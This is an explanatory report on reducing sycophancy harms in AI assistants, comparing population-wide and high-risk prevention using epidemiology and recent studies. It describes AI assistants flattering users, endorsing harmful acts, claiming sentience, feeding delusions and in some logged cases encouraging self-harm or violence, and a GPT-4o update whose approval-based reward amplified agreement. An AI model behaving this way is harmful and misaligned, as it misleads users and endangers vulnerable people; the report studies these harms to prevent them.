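# Reducing Sycophancy Harms in AI Assistants: Protecting Every User or Targeting Those at High Risk

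## What do population-wide and high-risk prevention mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with users, flatter them, and approve of what they have done or plan to do. Researchers call this sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. The harm is probably mild for many people, such as false confidence in a weak essay or a quarrel that drags on, but it may be severe for a few. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, note that high-profile incidents have linked sycophancy to delusions, self-harm and suicide.

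Public health has two ways to prevent harms that affect many people slightly and a few people severely. Population-wide prevention lowers everyone's risk a little, while high-risk prevention finds the people at highest risk and concentrates on them. Developers of AI assistants face much the same choice when they try to reduce the harms of sycophancy.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user asked a model whether it had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". This reply gives the user a flattering account of a two-year lie without telling them outright that they were right or making a claim that anyone could look up and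 refute. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, and distinguish it from agreement with a checkable error such as "Nice is the capital of France".

A model may also adopt a user's position without complimenting it, or compliment an argument and then reject it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that agreement and praise have separable mechanisms inside language models, so training one away may not remove the other. Agreement is not always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where the assistant validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

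The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with training on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. (The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) If raters lean toward replies that agree with them, the reward model can pick up the lean and the last step can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. Take a message that reveals a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the model's replies that endorse the belief before this training. When the training is light, that share changes by roughly

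$$\beta \; p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average scores of replies that endorse the belief and replies that correct it. Sycophancy rises whenever agreement scores higher on average. It barely moves if the model was already almost certain to correct the user, because $p$ is then close to zero.

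Raters favor agreeable replies less strongly than is usually suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded replies in three collections of human preferences. For each collection, they calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a set of crowdworker ratings from Anthropic, 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set with annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user deserved agreement. Even a small preference is enough for the formula to have an effect, but the same researchers also found other contributors to sycophancy. Automated judges, which developers use alongside human raters, can reward deference when their instructions stress qualities like supportiveness.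 Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Causes of cases and causes of rates

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, gave the classic statement of the two preventive strategies in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985). He separated two easily confused questions: why did this person fall ill, and why does this population have so much of the illness? He thought the answers could be quite different. Suppose everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Cigarettes would be causing lung cancer, but any study that compared patients with healthy people would lead researchers to conclude that it was a genetic disease, because both groups would smoke equally and differ only in inherited susceptibility.

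Rose's real example compared blood pressure in Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Individual readings varied to about the same extent in both groups, and Rose supposed that the reasons were much the same, mainly genetic. But the whole distribution was higher in London. Even a complete explanation of why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another would not explain why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

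In a 2001 commentary, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot imagines villages with and without clean water. A researcher who studies one village may find that children stay healthier in families that boil their water, and will advise the other families to do the same. A researcher who compares villages will ask for an engineer to provide clean water to the villages that lack it.

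Millions of people use an assistant's default model, with the same readiness to agree, much as a village shares one water supply. If investigators compare harmed and unharmed users of a single assistant, they may find that the harmed users were lonelier or already unwell, but miss the role of sycophancy because everyone in the study was exposed to it. Personalization weakens the water supply analogy somewhat, because it exposes users to different amounts of sycophancy. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that existing experiments on AI and health are poorly suited to studying chronic effects on whole populations. It proposes using methods from environmental epidemiology to distinguish a person's own use of AI from the AI in their surroundings.

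### Rose's two strategies

Each of Rose's questions has its own kind of prevention. The high-risk strategy is the one doctors find natural. They screen a population, pick out the people most likely to fall ill and treat them, which amounts to cutting off the top of the risk distribution (the spread of risk from the many at low risk to the few at high risk). Rose credited it with five strengths:

- The treatment suits the person who gets it.
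- The patient has a reason to cooperate.
- So does the doctor, who is uneasy about pressing advice on people who never asked for it.
- Scarce time and money go where the need is greatest.
- Where a treatment's side effects are about equal for everyone, the balance of benefit over harm is best in the people with most to gain.

He had seen the effect on motivation himself. His team screened some 20,000 male civil servants in London, selected about 1,500 smokers who had other signs of heart or lung risk, and counseled a randomly chosen half. Many of the counseled men quit, and he thought it was because they knew they had a special reason to.

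He first objected to screening, which is expensive, needs repeating as people change, and tends to attract those who need it least. The strategy also leaves the cause in place, so each generation brings new susceptible people for doctors to find. It asks those people to eat, drink or smoke differently from everyone around them, which few manage for long. Its benefits are also limited because it's hard to predict who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, the men with both risk factors and early signs of disease were 2% of the total. Within five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, against 4% of all men, but 88% of the heart attacks happened to men outside this group.

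The population-wide strategy (Rose's "population strategy") lowers the average level of a risk factor and so shifts the whole distribution. Rose called it radical, meaning that it addresses the root of the problem. Using data from the American town of Framingham, he calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. The strategy also works with social norms, since nobody has to keep persuading individuals not to smoke once not smoking is normal.

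Most of the drawbacks Rose listed arise because each person gains so little, which gives people little reason to take part. Doctors get discouraged when only 5 or 10% of their patients follow advice to stop smoking, and no patient thanks them for a heart attack that never happened. A small harm can also outweigh a small benefit. Clofibrate, a drug to lower cholesterol, seems to have killed more people than it saved in a World Health Organization trial, though it caused fatal complications in only about one per thousand people a year. Rose concluded that removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke, can be presumed safe to some degree, but anyone who adds a new protective agent must first prove it safe. Training an assistant not to flatter looks like removing an abnormal exposure, but a change that also made it cold or contrarian would be closer to giving people clofibrate, because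 it could introduce a new harm.

Rose thought the two strategies did not usually compete, but he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes of a population's rate of disease. He regarded the high-risk strategy as a temporary measure for use while those causes remain unknown or uncontrolled. Later critics, who had better risk scores, have disputed this priority, while *Sick individuals and sick populations: 20 years later* warns that relying too heavily on individual approaches may widen health inequalities.

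### The prevention paradox

Rose preferred population-wide prevention because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. He used births of children with Down's syndrome as an example. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but most mothers are young.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of Down's syndrome births |
|---|---|---|---|
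| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

Women under 30 had the lowest individual risk but still had half of the affected babies. Women aged 40 and over, whose risk was nearly twenty times as high or more, had 13%. A program limited to the older group would have missed 87% of cases even if it had prevented every case in that group.

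A measure that reaches the large low-risk group can therefore prevent many cases while doing almost nothing for any one member, since most would have been fine without it. Rose named this the prevention paradox and gave seat belts and immunization as examples. People find the idea hard to keep in mind. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the Cambridge philosopher John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who, just after lecturing on Rose's insight, complained that the police had fined a friend for driving at "just over 80" when they could have been chasing boy racers. John thinks this reaction is not simply irrational, because people have a duty to help those in the greatest danger as well as a duty to do the most good overall, and the two can conflict.

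The same pattern may hold for psychological harm, which is more relevant to AI assistants. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* reports Rose's estimate, from American survey data, that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression occurs in people whose symptoms fall below the threshold for a case.

But the prevention paradox depends on how risk is distributed, and it may not hold for every harm. A group that makes up 1% of a population will produce half of all cases if its members have about a hundred times the risk of everyone else. Some harms are quite possibly this concentrated, and a high-risk strategy could then reach far more of the cases. The paradox therefore can't settle which strategy suits sycophancy until researchers know how steeply risk rises among users.

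### Does the extreme move with the average?

Population-wide measures may help people at high risk as well as giving many others a small benefit. Rose and Day (1990) gave reason to think this in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, which re-examined data from Intersalt, an international blood pressure study of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. They compared each population's average for a characteristic with the share of people beyond a fixed cutoff, such as a blood pressure of 140 mm Hg or a body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) of 30. The correlations were 0.85 for blood pressure and hypertension, 0.94 for BMI and obesity, 0.97 for average alcohol intake and heavy drinking, and 0.78 for salt. Rose and Day concluded that such distributions "move up and down as a whole".

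If they do, a small general shift also protects the people at the far end, and by more than one might guess. In a bell-shaped distribution, 2.3% of people lie beyond a danger point set two standard deviations above the average. If everyone moves down by a fifth of a standard deviation, a change few of them would notice, that share falls to 1.4%. This prevents well over a third of the extreme cases without anyone having to identify the people at risk.

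The evidence does not fully support this inference. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, point out that Rose and Day compared different countries at one time and never followed a single population as it changed. The average and the number of extreme cases can also be highly correlated without a general shift. If only the heaviest people gain weight, the upper tail stretches and both rise. Penman and Johnson believed that something like this had happened in Mississippi between 1990 and 2003, where the distribution grew more lopsided while average BMI and obesity still correlated at 0.93.

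A much larger test mostly supported Rose. Iurilli, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous contributions of change in population distribution of body mass index*, pooled 2,896 studies with 187 million participants to estimate how much of the change in obesity from 1985 to 2016 could be explained by the change in average body mass index (BMI). In the regions where obesity grew most, the change in average BMI explained more than three-quarters of it. But it consistently explained less of the change in severe obesity. In sub-Saharan Africa and in East and Southeast Asia, underweight also fell by 20 to 80% less than the rise in average BMI implied, so the low end of the distribution shifted less than the average.

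Whether population-wide prevention would reduce the gravest harms from assistants depends largely on whether those harms are extreme forms of the ordinary ones. If a conversation that feeds a delusion is an extreme version of the conversation about the girlfriend, a less sycophantic default should make both less likely. If it has a different cause, the average conversation could improve while the worst cases remain as common, as partly happened with underweight.

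### The two strategies in an assistant

A population-wide strategy is any measure that applies to every user. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty is one example. During training, the developer subtracts points from replies that endorse the user's stance. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before, and it otherwise keeps the result as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. The developer can apply it without knowing anything about who the users are.

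A high-risk strategy applies only to people, accounts or conversations for which the developer has judged harm likely. For example, a company might use a classifier to flag conversations in which a user seems to be losing touch with reality, then send them to a more cautious model or apply stricter rules to them, a step called routing. The strategy aims to protect vulnerable users, who are more likely than most to be harmed by sycophancy because of a lasting trait, such as a psychotic illness, or a passing state, such as a week without sleep.

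This second approach depends on the accuracy of its detector, which epidemiologists describe with standard terms. Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition.

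A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the British cohort that Marmot describes, 95% of lung cancer deaths occurred in smokers, so smoking was a very sensitive marker, but its positive predictive value was low because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. They also note that both measures stay roughly constant across populations, while positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer. If severe harm is rare among an assistant's users, even a detector with high sensitivity and specificity may mostly flag people who were in no danger.

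## Who is harmed by sycophantic assistants, and how badly?

Sycophancy may do diffuse harm to many ordinary users by making them judge their own conduct less well, put off an apology or come to depend on the assistant. It may also do acute harm to a few, such as a delusion that wrecks a marriage, or a suicide. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to a flattering chatbot and measure a small change in their judgment, but they can't ethically try to bring on a delusion. Experiments have therefore measured diffuse harm fairly well, while most of the evidence on acute harm comes from case reports and companies' counts of worrying conversations.

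### Diffuse harm to ordinary users

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) first measured how often assistants take the user's side. They gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another language model picked out the replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The "action endorsement rate" is the share of those replies that endorsed it.

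On requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average (apparently in percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%). The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes. When they took an explicit side on a harmful act, they endorsed it 47% of the time, but most replies took no explicit side. A typical model took one in only 1,432 of the cases, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of all the harmful acts in the set.

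The team then ran three experiments with preregistered analyses and 2,405 participants in the United States. (The October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered two of them, with 1,604 participants.) In two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the human verdict. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight turns. Half of them used a version that endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the situation.

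| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

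The live chat was the most realistic test and produced the smallest effects, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a large change for one conversation. Participants' letters to the other person in the dispute also differed. Of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed source made a detectable difference to either rating, although participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. They also preferred the sycophantic replies and were more willing to return after receiving them.

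The effect depended little on who the participants were, which is the most useful result for choosing between the two strategies. It held after adjusting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, although in one experiment the effect on self-righteousness was stronger among people who viewed AI favorably or believed the adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. This is consistent with a harm that suits a population-wide strategy, but the traits they list don't include psychiatric history, so the result can't be extended to delusions.

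The experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. Participants in the comparison group got a reply that disapproved of their conduct, because people had often read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. That matters less to a developer choosing between a flattering default and a candid one, because the whole difference is relevant to that choice. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured intentions straight after a single exchange about a quarrel they had deliberately kept fairly minor, so we don't know whether anyone later lost a friend.

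The *Science* study covered only single conversations, so it also doesn't show what happens when people keep coming back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed participants who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good in the moment, but didn't bring the intellectual humility or stronger connection to the people in their lives that support from other humans usually brings. Participants also came to find human interaction more effortful and less satisfying. This change is modest for any one person, but it could matter a good deal if many people start to find their friends hard work by comparison.

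The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which the participants who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have isolated them, or isolated people may have used it more. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this line of research a subset of the most isolated participants drove the bad outcomes. A harm that looks widespread on average may therefore fall largely on a few people.

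### A test for individual deterioration

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that tested whether AI advice had lasting effects and whether it harmed individuals in ways that averages would not show. The researchers recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In eight, people discussed health, careers or relationships and received advice from the model, whose instructions varied on safety, how actionable its advice should be and the use of personal details. In the ninth, people chatted about their hobbies.

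Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice. They were nearly as likely to follow it when the stakes were high, and 62% did so even for the most severe problems. But the advice had no measurable benefit, and they felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation and no different at follow-up.

To look for individual harm, the researchers used two short questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. They counted how many people crossed the threshold for possible clinical illness and how many scored at least two points worse than before. By each measure, about 6 to 8% of participants in each condition had deteriorated. The rates were similar whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies.

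This is fairly reassuring about one session of everyday advice, but it says little about sycophancy. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how sycophantic the model was, and the hobby group talked to GPT-4o too. If its general manner did people harm, the harm would have raised the rate in every group and no difference would have appeared. Rose's imaginary study of lung cancer, in which everyone smoked, had the same flaw. (An exploratory analysis did find that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, but sycophancy as a whole showed no such link.)

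The trial also could not have detected a rare but severe harm. A harm that affected one person in a thousand would have added about two cases to the roughly 150 people who got worse anyway. The researchers rightly filtered the model's output, which made severe harm less likely. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

### Acute harm in the recorded cases

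In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs, totaling 391,562 messages, of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Participants came through a public survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. The team wrote 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and used a Gemini model to apply them. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time.

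About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient. One started out using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

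Sycophancy was very common in these logs, though its exact extent is unclear. Moore and colleagues put it at more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Their definition is broad enough to include summarizing what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. A narrower code, for attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, is more informative and applied to 37.5% of the chatbots' messages. For example, one user was told that an insight was the sort of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

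The responses to people in crisis were worse. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7%. They encouraged it in 33.3% according to the paper's main analysis, or 17% according to another passage. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

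These logs show what severe cases look like, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them, because there was no comparison group and the researchers dropped logs without signs of delusion. Of the chats whose model they could identify, most were with GPT-4o. OpenAI had once withdrawn an update to that model within days because it made the model too flattering. Only four users gave any demographic details, and the researchers had no official diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the 19 users were unusually vulnerable to begin with.

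Larger collections of cases also leave open how many other people were affected and how many of those counted would have fallen ill anyway. They include only people who came to someone's attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project and at least 14 deaths linked to the serious ones.

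### How many users show signs of trouble?

The companies that run assistants can at least report problems as a share of all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the following shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column applies each share to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
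|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures count people who show signs of these conditions, whether or not sycophancy harmed them. Any group of 800 million will include many people who are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some of them may have come to ChatGPT for help and got it. Others may be false alarms, which are common when a condition is this rare, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The rows can't be added together because one person may appear in several.

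The figures could also understate the problem. They cover one week, and the total over a year would be larger if different people showed signs at different times. They also leave out diffuse harms, such as a man deciding not to call his brother after reading a flattering reply.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, also examined the assistant's side of the conversation. It used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One measure was "reality distortion potential", a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. In a mild case, the assistant might let a wrong statistic pass, while in a severe one it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supplies fabricated information. The models also rated how vulnerable the user seemed, from coping well with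 stress to being in acute crisis.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second daily. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of moderate and severe reality distortion, well ahead of invented facts. The user typically asked for confirmation, received it from the assistant, and then expanded on the idea.

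Anthropic acknowledges that potential for harm is different from actual harm, which researchers can't directly confirm from a snapshot of a conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it, and most still held the belief. This figure is probably an undercount, since people seldom return to a chat to report what happened. But it counts conversations, so one very heavy user could account for many of them.

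The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total. A developer could therefore focus on riskier kinds of conversation without identifying vulnerable users.

### Do the severe cases involve vulnerable users?

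Rose's case for population-wide prevention depends on whether most cases come from the few people at high risk or the many at low risk. The Claude data come closest to settling this for assistants. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, and the more often there were signs that this potential had become actual distortion.

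This gradient combines distorted beliefs with distorted value judgments and actions, and moderate cases with severe ones. We can't calculate what share of cases with severe reality distortion potential involved a severely vulnerable user from the separate rates of each. Since severe vulnerability is more common, the share could in principle be anything from none to all.

What can be calculated is how much riskier the vulnerable conversations would have to be. Let $v$ be the share of conversations in which the user seems vulnerable, and let $r$ be how many times likelier severe distortion potential is in those conversations than in the rest. The vulnerable conversations then account for this share of the severe cases:

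$$\frac{r\,v}{r\,v + (1 - v)}$$

For severe vulnerability, $v$ is about 1 in 300. If the group also includes moderate vulnerability, $v$ is about 2%, based on the 31,222 such conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed out of the 1.5 million. The values of $r$ below are hypothetical.

| Risk compared with other conversations | Share of severe cases, if only severe vulnerability counts | Share of severe cases, if moderate vulnerability counts too |
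|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3% | 18% |
| 50 times | 14% | 52% |
| 100 times | 25% | 68% |
| 300 times | 50% | 86% |

A program that covered only people in acute crisis would thus miss most severe cases unless their conversations were more than about 300 times as risky as everyone else's. With the wider definition, a ratio of 50 would be enough for the program to cover half the cases. Even if someone published the true ratio, some of the link between vulnerability and distortion could be an artifact of the method. The same model rated the user and the assistant from the same transcript, and a user who describes a government plot may look vulnerable because of that description.

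People who disagree about the concentration of harm often seem to be counting different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT could cause serious trouble for "a very small percentage of users", those who were already mentally fragile. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk. They said that people prone to delusional thinking were among the users most vulnerable to constant validation. Such people may make up 5 to 15% of the population, according to studies their article doesn't name.

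If 5 to 15% of 800 million users have a predisposition, that is 40 to 120 million people, or 70 to 210 times as many as showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. The two figures are compatible because most people with a predisposition are not ill at any given moment. Altman's phrase may well be right about the number of people in serious trouble, but it could be badly wrong about how many people a strategy aimed at high-risk users would have to watch over.

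Some users are probably more vulnerable than others. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have seen such cases in British mental health clinics, point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so lose the friends who would have told them they were wrong. The team also simulated the feedback loop between user and chatbot, using one copy of a small OpenAI model as a user with varying levels of paranoia and another as the chatbot. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the simulation is much stronger evidence of how chatbots adapt to a paranoid user than of what people then come to believe.

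### Can it happen to a user who isn't vulnerable?

Some recorded cases involve users who did not seem fragile. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could produce this result even in a perfectly rational person.

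The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth. In a fraction $\pi$ of the rounds, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making something up if necessary. In the other rounds, it is impartial and reports one of the two pieces at random. The user takes every report as impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

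With these settings, each report in favor of the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, 12 more reports for the claim than against it will make her more than 99% confident in it, which is how Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral. If chance tips her slightly toward the false claim early on, she voices it more often and so receives more support for it.

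In a simulation of 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in just 10% of rounds, and they happened in half of conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. A chatbot that made up random claims, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage at every level.

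Two remedies reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The first barred the chatbot from saying anything false, but it could still choose which truths to mention, and a biased selection was enough to mislead some users. The second warned the user, who then tried to estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its reports accordingly. This made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10 to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the flattery was obvious enough for the warned user to recognize it. When the simulation combined both remedies, the chatbot limited to true statements misled warned users more often than the one that could lie, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

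The model's most important feature for prevention is that its naive users all start with the same belief and reason in the same way, yet by chance some end up sure of the truth and others sure of the falsehood. If real spirals worked this way, acute harm would be rare and severe, but there would be no high-risk group to identify beforehand. A less sycophantic default would still prevent cases, because spirals among these users become more common as the rate of sycophancy rises.

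But the model shows only that this can happen, not how often. The researchers chose its parameters for plausibility and did not fit them to data. Users who start out more confident of the truth spiral less. The simulated user also learns about the question only from the chatbot, whereas most people can also consult friends, doctors and newspapers. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist, but that seems too strong for the unwarned version. That reasoner gives full weight to every message because it wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial, so a real person who only half-listens would be safer, though less rational by this standard.

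An experiment with real people supports a milder version of the argument. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while interacting with an AI agent. Much like purely confirming evidence, a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. Ordinary users can evidently become surer of a mistaken idea, but being wrong about a puzzle is very different from believing one is trapped in a false universe. No study has yet measured how many people progress from such mistakes to delusions, or whether those who do were vulnerable at the start.

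## How far can sycophancy be lowered for every user?

Most people who use an assistant talk to its default model, so a developer can make the assistant more or less sycophantic for most of them at once by changing that model. OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering with updates in the spring of 2025. Developers have since reduced sycophancy by changing how they train, instruct and test their models, although some of these reductions only reversed earlier increases.

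### How ChatGPT became more flattering

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April 25 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favored agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

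OpenAI then compared a few candidate versions on a small share of its users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it trusted the favorable A/B results over the team's impression. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase.

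Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

The previous version, a March update called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback removed only the latest increase in sycophancy, and GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

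### Did the worst cases become more common?

The nearly 50 mental health crises that the *New York Times* found among ChatGPT users fit Rose and Day's claim that the number of extreme cases in a population rises and falls with the average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the crises occurred after the chatbot had become overly agreeable. It told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. In March, Altman began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

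These cases can't prove that the updates caused more crises, because nobody knows the rate of crises per user before and after each update. Reporters collected cases as they came to light, while ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, to 800 million by the autumn. Even if the rate per user had stayed constant, that growth would have produced 60% more cases.

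OpenAI could not supply the missing rates because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its estimates of how many users show such signs date from after GPT-5's release, so there is no comparable figure for GPT-4o. Futurism reports that the researchers who studied the chat logs of the 19 harmed users had too little data to judge one model safer than another, and that they found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5 as well.

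### Changing what training rewards

One way to reduce sycophancy is to correct the reward. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty corrects the reward more directly. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on which users supply the feedback.

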